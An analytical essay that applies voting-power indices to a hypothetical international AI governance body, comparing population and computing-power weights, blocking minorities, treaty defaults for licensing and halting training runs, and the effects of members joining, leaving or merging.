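Only about 7.5% of all possible coalitions among 193 states contain at least 107 members, even without a population condition. Adding the 65% population condition reduces the share of coalitions that can pass a decision to roughly 2.3%, compared with 13.2% in the EU. Every member would then have more than forty times as much power to prevent decisions as to initiate them.

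### India, China and the 35% line

A group can block a decision by weight if it has more than 35% of the members' total population. On the 2023 figures, India and China together have 35.6%, so they could block any decision even if the other 191 governments all supported it.

India and China may be about to lose that joint veto. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research institute JIRCAS, puts India at 1.48 billion people in July 2026, China at 1.41 billion and the world at 8.3 billion. Together the two countries have 34.8% of the world's population, or almost exactly 35% if only UN members count. These figures are too rounded to show whether the pair is above or below 35%. China's population is shrinking while the world's grows, and the pair's share fell by nearly 0.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. A treaty that counted Hong Kong and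 Macao as part of China would add about 0.1 points, enough to delay the loss by some months.

No other group that small comes close. A group that includes India but not China needs at least seven members to block by weight: India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. A group with neither country needs at least nineteen.

The EU requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. No two EU states have the 35% of the population needed to block, so this rule only stops groups of three. In a worldwide body, it would also stop India and China, which together have 2.9 billion people, from blocking decisions on their own. Any two other states could restore their veto by joining them, even Tuvalu and Nauru, which have 22,000 inhabitants between them. If negotiators kept the EU's proportion of members instead of the same number, a blocking minority would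 need 29 states, so India and China would need 27 partners.

The clause would affect the power indices less. It changes the result of an ordering only if the states in the last three places could block by weight. With 193 members, the chance that India and China are both among the last three is 6/(193 × 192), or 0.016%. In the EU, 21 of the 2,925 possible groups of three can block by weight, or 0.7%.

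### The smallest state's index by hand

Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 people, so adding it would almost never bring a coalition up to 65% of the population. Its index is therefore almost exactly P/193, where P is the chance that, when Tuvalu completes the required number of members, the 106 ahead of it already have 65% of the population. P depends mostly on whether India and China are among those 106.

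| Giants among the 106 | Chance of this | Population still needed from the others | Average those others bring | Chance they bring enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | about 91% |
| One | 49.7% | about 47.2% | 35.6% | well under 1% |
| Neither | 19.9% | 65% | 36.0% | none |

The first column of chances comes from counting. If 106 of the 192 states are drawn at random, the probability that both giants are among them is (106 × 105)/(192 × 191), or 30.4%. The last column is based on a bell curve for the other states' combined share of population, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. If neither giant has joined, the 65% threshold cannot be reached, because all the other states together have only 64.4%.

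P is therefore about 0.304 × 0.91, or 28%, and Tuvalu's index is about 0.14%. An equal share would be 1/193, or 0.52%, so Tuvalu would have a little over a quarter of an equal share, a slightly larger fraction than Malta has in the EU. The underlying shares have barely changed since 2023, and the 2026 figures give the same 0.14%.

A heavier member never has less power than a lighter one, so each of the 87 smallest states has an index of at least 0.14%. Together they have at least 12% of the power with 2.4% of the people. Tuvalu's departure would defeat roughly one in eight winning coalitions, so its power to prevent decisions is larger than its index. But almost all of those coalitions include both India and China.

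Changing the thresholds has the same effects as in the smaller bodies. Requiring 50% of the states would lower Tuvalu's index to about 0.09%, while requiring 67% would raise it to about 0.27%. If the body still required 107 states but lowered the population threshold to 55%, the index would rise to about 0.25%, because a coalition with only one of the giants could often win.

India's index depends on whether China has already joined. If it has, India is pivotal when it joins anywhere from 107th to about 142nd, while the others are still short of 65% of the population without it. If China has not joined, India is pivotal from about 141st place to last. Adding up India's chance of being pivotal at each place gives about 30 out of 193, or 16%, and China's index is about the same. The United States, with 4.3% of the population, would have about 3% of the power.

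### Computing power as the weight

Votes in an AI body could follow population because people would bear the risks. But the body would license chips and training runs, so its members could decide that votes should follow computing power. The research group Epoch AI has the best public estimates. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

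With those weights and a threshold of 65%, the United States meets the weight condition alone, and the other 192 states, with 28% of the weight, cannot meet it without the United States. The formula for an indispensable member, (n − k + 1)/n, therefore gives the United States an index of 87/193, or 45.1%. The other members share the remaining 106/193 equally, at 0.29% each.

| Member | Share of population | Index with population weights | Index with computing weights |
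|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9% | about 16% | 0.29% |
| China | 17.7% | about 16% | 0.29% |
| United States | 4.3% | about 3% | 45.1% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | about 0.14% | 0.29% |

China, the world's second-largest holder of AI chips, would have exactly as much voting power as Tuvalu, because whether a coalition met the weight threshold would depend only on whether it included the United States. Either country would need 86 partners to block a decision.

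Tuvalu's index is twice as high under computing weights as under population weights. Under computing weights, a state can be pivotal on the count of members whenever the United States is among the 106 members ahead of it, which has a 55% probability, whereas under population weights both India and China usually have to be among them.

The result doesn't depend on the exact estimates. Any weight threshold above 28% and up to 72% produces the same winning coalitions, and the United States would keep its veto under any threshold that requires a majority of the weight. China would get a veto only if the threshold were above 90%.

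Other ways of counting computing power give China anything from 5% to 18%:

- By location of large computing clusters, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China at 15%.
- By ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned 71%, wherever their data centres were.
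- By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, as 何 reports, because it relies more on slower models.

The United States stays above 65% on the first two measures, so China would still have an index of 0.29%. Counting chips without regard to speed could put the United States below 65%. China's weight would then begin to matter, but the United States would keep its veto unless its share fell to 35% or less.

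Governments would still argue over whether to count computing power by location or by ownership. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, a treaty would have to specify whether the United States or Norway casts the votes for it. Governments would also have a reason to build more data centres, since each one would add to their voting weight, even though the body is meant to restrain frontier training.

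Weights based on computing power would also need frequent revision, since national shares can shift within a few years. According to 何, the United States acquired 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of that added since 2022. Population weights change slowly enough for the EU to revise them once a year.

Computing power is harder to count reliably than population. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. China could claim votes for those chips only by declaring them, which would expose the breach of American export controls.

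### Blended weights and basic votes

Negotiators could base a fraction *a* of each state's weight on computing power and the rest on population. The American share would then be 72*a* + 4.3(1 − *a*) percent. With a 65% threshold, the United States could veto alone if its share passed 35%, which happens when *a* is about 0.45. An even split would give it 38% of the weight, and so a veto. If computing power counted for 40%, it would have about 31% and would need a partner to block on weight.

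The IMF already uses a blended formula to set the quotas that its members' votes depend on. The formula combines the size of each economy with its openness to trade, its exposure to financial swings and its reserves, as Forethought describes. It also compresses the results slightly to narrow the gap between large and small economies. Whoever chooses the coefficients in such a formula decides whether a particular country falls above or below the veto line.

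The IMF and the World Bank's lending arm also divide about 5% of all votes, known as basic votes, equally among their members. Under computing weights, reserving 5% of the votes in this way would lower the American share from 72% to about 68% and leave every member's power unchanged. Once basic votes reached about 10%, the United States could no longer meet the weight threshold alone, but it would keep its veto until basic votes made up more than half of all votes.

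### Paired thresholds in existing organisations

Several organisations already require important decisions to meet two conditions. The table compares the rules for four of them. The IMF's rules come from its own legal texts, and the others come from Forethought's review.

| Organisation and decision | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, amending the charter | three-fifths of members | 85% of votes |
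| IMF, expelling a member | a majority of governors | 85% of votes |
| International Development Association (IDA), amending the charter | three-fifths of members | 80% of votes |
| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), some major decisions | two-thirds of votes | 55% of shares |
| International Seabed Authority, substantive council decisions | two-thirds of the council | approval in each of its chambers |

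IDA, which lends to the poorest countries, and MIGA, which insures foreign investment against political risks, both belong to the World Bank Group. Amendments at IDA need 80% of the votes, so a member needs more than 20% to block one alone, while 15% is enough at the IMF.

At the IMF, a required number of members protects small states only on the most basic questions, when the Fund amends its charter or expels a country. Under the IMF's list of special majorities, the Fund needs 70% of the votes to set the interest rate on its reserve asset and 85% to distribute more of that asset, with no minimum number of members for either.

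The member count can still delay a decision that has plenty of votes behind it. The IMF's record of acceptances gives three-fifths of the membership as 113. Exactly 113 members had accepted an amendment expanding the Fund's investment authority when it entered into force, so without any one of them it would have fallen short on the count. An amendment on members' voice and participation entered into force with 117 acceptances, more than the count required, so it had probably been waiting for enough votes. Governments that had not accepted may only have been slow to ratify, but under this rule a slow government has the same effect as one that objects.

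MIGA instead adjusts votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals, according to Forethought. An AI body could do the same for states with frontier developers and states without them. This would protect the second group, but it would not give China as many votes as the United States. If those two were the only states with frontier developers and divided their half of the votes in proportion to their computing power, the United States would have 44% of all votes and China 6%. At a two-thirds threshold, only the United States could block alone.

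The Seabed Authority's council does not weight votes. It divides members into chambers by their interests, and a majority of any one chamber can block a decision. Organisations that regulate commodities have similarly required separate majorities of exporters and importers, but with votes weighted by trade. In an AI body, the United States and China could form a chamber of two. Each would have a veto if decisions needed the approval of a majority in that chamber, since a majority of two is two. The other states could sit in their own chambers and keep a say, which they would not have in the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose.

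### Which weights could governments accept?

A theoretical result by Kurz and colleagues supports giving governments power in proportion to population, which is why Petróczy and Csató compare each EU government's index with its share of the population. If people in the same country tend to hold similar views, and each government votes as its median citizen would, then proportional power gives citizens everywhere equal influence. The assumption that governments vote this way is hard to defend for 193 governments, many of which do not answer to voters. The double majority also departs from proportionality for the least populous states, giving Tuvalu more than a thousand times its proportional share.

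The United States would have little reason to accept the argument anyway. If votes were weighted by population, it could block on weight only with India or China and at least five other states, or with eighteen others if neither India nor China joined. It would have a veto of its own only if the threshold were above 95.7%. An 85% threshold like the IMF's would give vetoes only to India and China.

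India and China would have the opposite objection to computing weights. India is unlikely to accept an index of 0.29% when population weights would give it 16%. Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, which have more than 200 million people each, would also lose most of their influence. The choice is less clear for small states. Their index is higher under computing weights, but every decision would then need American consent. Under either rule, 87 refusals would be enough for them to block a decision.

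After the Second World War, about 20% of the 266 organisations in a dataset that Forethought cites used weighted votes, 45% used majority votes and 35% required unanimity. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, though some still supported it in development banks and commodity agreements. Rich countries with small shares have been more willing to accept it. The Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with around 1% of the votes and the United Kingdom with around 3%.

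Forethought suspects that governments may accept unequal votes mainly where members contribute substantial amounts of money. IDA fits that pattern. The preamble to the World Bank's *IDA Articles of Agreement* refers to increasing the flow of capital to less-developed countries, so a government with few votes could still expect loans. A body that only approved or refused training runs would have nothing comparable to offer. Votes based on equity in a joint project, as in Forethought's design, are closer to the banks' model.

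Countries without money at stake have refused weighted voting even when that kept the United States from joining, as the Seabed Authority's members did in 1994. An AI body probably could not make the same choice and still do its job, because most of the computing power it was meant to regulate would be outside its reach.

Negotiators who could not choose between population and computing power might require both, along with the count of states. A decision would need 107 states with 65% of the population and 65% of the computing power. The United States would have a veto, India and China would have a joint veto as long as they together held more than 35% of the population, and any 87 states could block. Only about 1.4% of coalitions could pass a decision. Tuvalu's index would fall to about 0.085%, because it could supply the 107th vote only when the United States and, in nearly every case,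 both India and China had already agreed. China still could not block alone, so even this rule would not give it parity with the United States.

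## Does a blocking minority stop training or stop safeguards?

A blocking minority can do either, because blocking a decision leaves in place whatever happens if the body decides nothing. In the seven-member body, the three small states can block together when a decision needs five members and 65% of the population. If no training run may start without the body's approval, they can stop a run by withholding their votes. If runs may continue unless the body votes to halt them, they can keep a dangerous run going.

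If all coalitions are equally likely, a training run that needs approval from that body goes ahead 12.5% of the time. If members must instead vote to stop the run, it goes ahead 87.5% of the time. Every member's Shapley–Shubik index is the same in both cases.

### Four decisions

| Decision | If the body decides nothing | Whom a veto serves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing a run | The run does not start | Governments that think the run too dangerous |
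| Halting a run under way | Training continues | The developer and its home government |
| Tightening a compute limit | The old, looser limit stays | Governments that want larger runs |
| Relaxing a compute limit | The old, stricter limit stays | Governments that want to keep runs small |

Small states lose much of their influence once training begins. In the seven-member body, they can together refuse a licence, but halting training requires votes from both large states and at least three others. A large state that is home to the developer can therefore prevent a halt alone.

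The initial limit matters a lot in a treaty that caps compute. Suppose the seven members have one vote each and any change needs five votes. The most cautious government wants a limit of 10²² FLOP, the next wants 10²³, and so on up to 10²⁸. If the treaty starts at 10²⁶, only four members want a lower limit, and if it starts at 10²⁴, only four want a higher one. Any initial limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ would therefore stay in place. If changes required unanimity, any initial limit from 10²² to 10²⁸ would stay in place.

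But a fixed limit gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is one reason they would restrict research on algorithms as well. If the seven governments care about capability, each one's preferred limit will fall at the same rate. If the limit starts at 10²⁴ operations, five of them would want it lowered after just over four years. By then, a run of the permitted size would achieve what took about 10²⁶ operations at the start.

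Under Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), the parties would review the limit at least once a year. If a review ended without agreement, the old limit would presumably stay in place.

### Defaults in two draft treaties

The two most detailed drafts have opposite defaults for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It site, a government reports a planned run to the agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. This favours training only slightly, because there is no limit on how often the agency can give notice that it needs more time. The government can then only appeal against excessive delay. The rule would matter most if the agency had stopped functioning, for instance because a budget dispute had left it without staff.

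Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run of this size, so the run can't begin if either side doesn't respond. If China recalled its inspectors during a trade dispute, no such run could begin in any member country.

In both drafts, the technical body can pause a training run without waiting for governments to vote if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. This reverses the default, because the run then stays stopped until the body judges that it can safely continue. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, however, the American and Chinese vetoes over the technical body seem to cover pauses, so either government could keep its own company's run going.

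Both drafts let the head of the technical staff change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the fifteen council members try for 24 hours to reach consensus and then vote, with a tie counting as rejection. Six members can prevent a vote by staying away. This would make an emergency tightening lapse, but it would also block a proposal to raise a limit and so keep the stricter limit in force.

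In Scher and colleagues' agreement, either the United States or China can make an emergency tightening lapse by withholding approval. Routine decisions of the technical body seem to stand unless one of the two governments vetoes them, so an emergency measure needs more support to last than a routine one. This protects governments from an official who overreacts, but it gives the official only a month to convince both that the danger is real.

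### Chip rules that expire

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which the default would take effect inside the chips. Each set of rules would need every approver's signature and would expire after perhaps three months. A chip without a newer set by then would lock down. The expiry is meant to make owners install the latest rules, but a deadlock among the approvers would also shut down chips that run existing models.

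One approver could then demand large concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would disable only its rivals' chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. New rules would still need every approver's signature, so a deadlock would leave the old rules in force, which the most risk-tolerant approver might prefer.

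The number of signatures needed for an extension is a compromise between two kinds of abuse. If one is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If all must sign, any approver can cause a lockdown by refusing. With m approvers and e signatures needed, any e of them can misuse an extension and any m − e + 1 can block one. These numbers add up to m + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can threaten the third with a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical protections against secret extensions, such as signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

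Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto, since AI development would then continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. This would be easier to accept if expired chips reverted to baseline rules that allowed most uses of existing models but no frontier research, because a veto would then stop new development without cutting off services people already rely on. But a baseline would be hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

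Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only be loosened. Governments might start with very strict rules after a serious accident and then add exceptions. A veto could then only preserve restrictions. The weakness is again algorithmic progress, which could make smaller training runs dangerous when governments could no longer lower the limit.

### How a limit ends

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at arms control and environmental treaties for ways to end a limit on training. None of these treaties sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

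Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to a two-year extension or end the agreement. On a plain reading, the limit would expire if they agreed on nothing. Finke assumes the NATO countries and China would sign. If all of them had to agree, Iceland, with about 400,000 people, could end the limit for everyone by refusing both the conditions and the extension. To avoid such deadlocks, Finke suggests the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

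Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, so a government that refuses to agree to a change keeps the limit in force. General treaty law has a similar default. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, allows a treaty to end either under its own terms or by consent of all the parties. Without such terms, even the smallest party can prevent the treaty from ending. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, notice from one government could end the treaty for all of them after a minimum period, and Japan gave that notice.

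A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Developers can also spend the final months preparing to expand. Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The withdrawal clause is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement is catching up, and Finke would leave it out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

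### Reversing the vote or lowering the bar

EU governments often deadlock in at least one area of safety, the authorisation of genetically modified food and feed, which they vote on by double majority. According to the European Commission's 2016 review of the procedure, they had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation. Every vote, including those in the appeal committee, had ended in "no opinion".

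Such results are not surprising under the Council's thresholds. The 13.2% that Petróczy and Csató calculated for majorities in favour also applies to majorities against, so if every government votes yes or no, about 74% of the possible splits give neither side enough votes. The decisions then fell to the Commission by default, and it acknowledged that it systematically took them without the support of a qualified majority. Opponents with a blocking minority therefore could not stop an authorisation.

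A reverse qualified majority makes a proposal take effect unless enough governments reject it. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) uses this rule to enforce budget discipline in the euro area. Once the Council finds that a government has failed to act on its recommendations, the Commission recommends that the country lodge a deposit worth 0.2% of its GDP. The deposit requirement becomes binding unless the Council rejects it by qualified majority within ten days.

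If all 27 EU states voted this way under the present thresholds, only 13.2% of coalitions could stop a penalty. The thirteen smallest states can together block an ordinary law, and under this rule they could also keep a penalty in force.

The same device could help an AI body stop a training run. Suppose the technical staff of the seven-member body recommend halting a run in one of the large states. If the members have to vote for the halt, that state can veto it. If the halt stands unless they vote to lift it, the state needs the votes of the other large state and three lighter members. The three small states could then together keep the run stopped.

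The drawback is that whoever makes the proposal gains power. Seikel (2016) argues that the EU's apparently technical change shifted the balance of power between the Commission and the member states. In an AI body, small states could uphold a halt only if the staff recommended one.

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, instead lowered its voting threshold for some decisions if members had not agreed after 60 days. The 1964 agreement, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points. After 60 days, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 for some of these, including the choice of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches.

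The negotiators chose the lower figure precisely. Members other than the United States had 39 points, and the Europeans held 30.5 of them. At first, blocking a decision took more than 26.5 points, so the Europeans could do it together. After 60 days, it took more than 30.5, and they fell just short. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 points the United States needed.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Europe could delay an Intelsat decision but not block it permanently, while the United States needed some support from its allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

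For an AI body, the effect of a falling threshold would depend on the decision. If the number of members needed for a licence fell from five to four after 60 days, the three small states could no longer veto a run, only delay it by two months. The same change for halts would make it harder for small states to block a halt to a dangerous run, but each large state would keep its veto because of its population.

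### Should governments have vetoes over AI development?

The main argument for a high bar for approval is that wrongly approving a training run could do much more harm than wrongly refusing one. The body can approve a refused run the next year, so a wrong refusal only delays the benefits. But if it wrongly approves a run and people lose control of the resulting system, later votes may not help. If a dangerous run would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, approval would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were below 1%. Scher and colleagues likewise argue for conservative limits because the point at which training becomes dangerous is so uncertain.

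However, unanimity may be less safe than it looks. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that juries whose members vote strategically are more likely to convict an innocent defendant under unanimity than under majority rule. A World Economic Forum (2015) discussion of decisions about Greece's place in the euro drew on their work.

The same could happen with licences. Suppose seven governments each test a planned run in private, each test is right 80% of the time, and safe and dangerous runs are equally common. If one government's test indicates danger, its vote matters only if the other six vote yes. If those six are following their own tests, there are six safe results and one dangerous result, so the odds that the run is safe are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The government may therefore vote yes despite its own result. Once several governments reason this way, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence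 of safety. Sharing the results before the vote would remove most of the problem. A government that feared human extinction might also vote no even at those odds.

Governments might also trade their votes for other benefits. A small state may have no opinion on a training run's safety but withhold its approval until it gets aid or access to chips. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome this leverage if it led to fairer sharing of the benefits or higher safety standards. But if a government's demands have nothing to do with safety, it benefits from its veto and the run goes ahead anyway.

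Hosli (2004) describes choosing a decision rule as a trade-off between each government's sovereignty and the body's capacity to act. An AI body that almost never licensed anything might lose members. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by making safeguards easier to pass than permissions. In the earlier example, seven governments have preferred limits that run from 10²² to 10²⁸ FLOP. If any three could lower the limit but raising it took five, the limit would settle at 10²⁴ wherever it began, because three governments would vote to lower anything higher and five would vote to raise anything lower. Opposing camps could never both have enough votes, because three and five add up to more than seven. As algorithms improved, the three most cautious governments could keep lowering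 the limit without waiting four years for a fifth vote.

The difficulty would be getting the leading AI powers to join, because other governments could overrule the United States and China and tighten the limits on American and Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues' agreement, by contrast, gives each of the two countries a veto.

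## How does power move when members join, leave or merge?

A body that requires 55% of its members to agree must round up to a whole number of governments. With seven members it needs four votes, since 55% of seven is 3.85, and with eight it needs five. The population threshold changes smoothly as members join or leave, but the required number of members either stays the same or jumps by one. A state can therefore gain or lose power when another state joins, regardless of the newcomer's views on AI. This would happen repeatedly in a body that started small and grew.

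### A small state joins or leaves

Under the EU's percentages, a decision in the seven-member body needs 65% of the population and 55% of the members, and each small state has an index of 2.9%. In this example, an eighth member joins with a population equal to 2% of the seven members' total.

The weight threshold rises to 65% of 102, or 66.3 units. If one large state votes no, the other members have only 66 units between them, so each large state narrowly keeps its veto. The count threshold rises to five. A small state is now pivotal when both large states and exactly two of the other five lighter members come before it. There are 10 such coalitions, each contributing 4! × 3! / 8! = 1/280, so its index is 10/280, or 3.6%.

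Suppose instead that one of the three small states leaves. The weight threshold falls to 63.7 units, and each large state keeps its veto because the other five members hold only 62. Since 55% of six is 3.3, a decision still needs four votes. A small state is pivotal when it joins after both large states and exactly one of the other three lighter members. There are three such coalitions, and each adds 3! × 2! / 6! = 1/60 to the small state's index, for a total of 5%.

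| Members | Must agree | Share of members this requires | Each large state | Each medium or small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 2.9% |
| 8 (a small state joins) | 5 | 62.5% | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| 6 (a small state leaves) | 4 | 66.7% | 40.0% | 5.0% |

Small states gain power both when the eighth member joins and when a member leaves, because rounding raises the share of members that must agree. If the body had still needed only four votes after the eighth member joined, each small state's index would have fallen to 1.8%. If it had needed only three after the departure, the index would have fallen to 1.7%.

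A ninth member with 2 units would raise a small state's index again, to 5.2%. The count threshold would stay at five, which by itself should hurt the small states, but each large state would then have 36 of 104 units, or 34.6%, and would lose its veto. Anyone negotiating an accession therefore has to check whether it moves a member across the veto line as well as how it affects the count threshold.

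### Brexit and later exits

Changes in membership could increase a small state's power even before the Council adopted the double majority. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018) calculate in *Brexit* that if France had left the original six-member Council and the threshold had dropped from 12 votes to 9, Luxembourg's power index would have risen from zero to 13.3%. Luxembourg actually gained power when Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), Brams and Affuso named this the paradox of new members, in which an existing member's power can grow even as its share of the votes shrinks.

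Brexit reduced the number of states that had to agree from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) found that Brexit raised Germany's Shapley–Shubik index from 14.4% to 17.3%, a gain of a fifth. Most other states gained less, and the four smallest lost power. Malta's index fell by 3.5%, although its share of both the population and the membership rose.

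Kirsch and colleagues also tested what would have happened if the Council had kept requiring 16 states. They used the Banzhaf index for this test, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the direction is clear. Germany, France and Italy would each have lost a little power, and Malta would have gained 24%. Much of the apparent effect of the United Kingdom's departure came from requiring one fewer state.

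Another exit would have the opposite effect, because the Council would still need 15 states (55% of 26 is 14.3). Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2022), in *Exits from the European Union and Their Effect on Power Distribution*, calculated the result for every possible leaver and found that small states would generally gain most. They also point out that the EU had 27 members before Croatia joined in 2013, so a British exit then would have left the requirement at 15 and favoured the smaller countries.

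Poland's exit would raise the power of both large and small states, and only some medium-sized states would lose power. It is the only exit that the states gaining power could have passed under the Council's own double majority.

These calculations include a correction that an AI body would also need. Petróczy and colleagues treat the index as a state's expected share of the EU budget. Because the budget shrinks when a contributor leaves, they multiply each index by the fraction of the budget that remains. If Germany left, that fraction would be 0.711, and only Poland and the smallest states would gain.

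When a member leaves an AI body, the body controls less computing power, so a small state could be wrong to welcome a departure just because its own voting power index rises. Suppose one of the two large states leaves the seven-member body. The remaining large state still has a veto, four of the six members must agree, and each small state's index more than triples, from 2.9% to 10%. But if the departing state had 72% of the members' computing power, as the United States has of the world's, the body would control only 28% of what it did before. Multiplying a small state's 10% by 0.28 gives 2.8%, slightly less than it started with. The same adjustment leaves the remaining large state with 14%, down from 42.9%.

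### Enlargement

Kovács and colleagues looked at two steps of EU enlargement. Six Western Balkan countries join first, counting Kosovo, and Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia follow.

| Council | States that must agree | Share of states this requires | Smallest states' power, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 members, before Brexit | 16 | 57.1% | Slightly higher |
| 27 members, today | 15 | 55.6% | – |
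| 26 members, after another exit | 15 | 57.7% | Higher |
| 33 members, with the Western Balkans | 19 | 57.6% | Higher |
| 36 members, with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia | 20 | 55.6% | Lower |

The Western Balkan countries would add four member states to the EU but only 3.9% to its population. The largest members would lose voting power and the smallest would gain it. If the next three countries, including Ukraine, also joined, all 27 present members would have less power than they do today. Germany's power index would fall from 18.1% to 15.6%, and Ukraine would rank fifth with 6.8%.

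The formula for a very small state explains why Malta would gain power from six new members but lose it from nine. Malta's index is close to P/n, where n is the number of members and P is the chance that a coalition has enough people when Malta brings it to the required number of states. Each new member increases n, which dilutes Malta's power, but requiring a larger share of states raises P. Montenegro has nearly the same population as Malta, so its index in the enlarged Council shows roughly what Malta's would be. Multiplying each index by the number of members gives a P of about 22% today, 29% with 33 members and 23% with 36. With 33 members, the rise in P outweighs the dilution. With 36, the required share of states is exactly five-ninths, as it is today, so P is almost unchanged and the larger n lowers Malta's index.

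A very populous new member also changes the competition among large states. Turkey has about as many people as Germany, and its accession would reduce the voting power of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain by almost 20%, according to earlier research that Petróczy and Csató summarise.

Since the EU admits a country only if every existing member agrees, Malta could in principle accept the first group and refuse the second. The first group would add only about 0.04 percentage points to Malta's index, but the second would then remove about 0.24 points, more than a quarter of its power. A single accession can matter even more in a young AI body, where each member is a larger part of the count. In the earlier example, adding the ninth member raises a small state's index by more than two-fifths. Members could reduce these jumps by fixing the required number for each size of membership in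 the treaty, instead of using a percentage.

### Merging into one member

States can also merge into a single member. If the three small states in the seven-member body merged, the body would have five members and need three votes, since 55% of five is 2.75. The merged member has 6% of the population, and the large states keep their vetoes. It is pivotal only when both large states, and nobody else, come before it. This has a probability of 2! × 2! / 5! = 1/30, so its index is 3.3%. The three states had a combined index of 8.6% as separate members.

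The three states lose power because merging leaves them with one vote instead of three in the count. If the merged member could cast three votes, the requirement would stay at four of seven. The member would be pivotal when it joined after both large states alone, or after both large states and one medium state, and its index would be 13.3%. Merging can therefore reduce the small states' power by more than half or increase it by more than half, depending on how many votes they keep.

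Groups in the EU Council would also gain power by merging if they kept their separate votes. France and Germany have 31.7% of the power when they act separately, and Kovács and colleagues calculate that they would have 41.1% as a single player with two votes. The ten states that joined in 2004 would go from about 19% to 26.8%.

However, states that merge can lose combined power even if they keep all their votes. If the two large states in the seven-member body merged and kept both votes, their combined index would fall from 85.7% to 66.7%, because two vetoes would become one. The merged state would still have more power than either large state had alone. This is consistent with Felsenthal and Machover's test for a reasonable power measure, described in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), which requires only that a bloc have at least as much power as any of its members had separately.

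### One European vote or twenty-seven

The EU already faces this choice in an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but no other ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

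The Council of Europe's AI convention sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover the licensing of training runs. Its parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments. EU governments approved the convention on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU will seek 27 votes in the conference, one for each member state, and the European Commission would cast them.

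The reasoning is in a draft from the previous July, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). Because the convention largely overlaps with the EU's AI Act, only the EU has the legal power to conclude it, so only the EU should become a party. A single vote would not reflect the EU's weight in the Council of Europe, to which all 27 EU member states belong.

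If all 21 signatories ratified and the conference decided by simple majority, the EU would have 27 votes against the other parties' 20 and would decide everything alone. It would keep that position until there were 27 other parties. If decisions needed two-thirds, or 32 of the 47 votes, the EU would need five partners. Its index would then be 16/21, or 76%, and each other party's would be 1.2%. If the EU had one vote instead of 27, its index would be 4.8%, the same as San Marino's.

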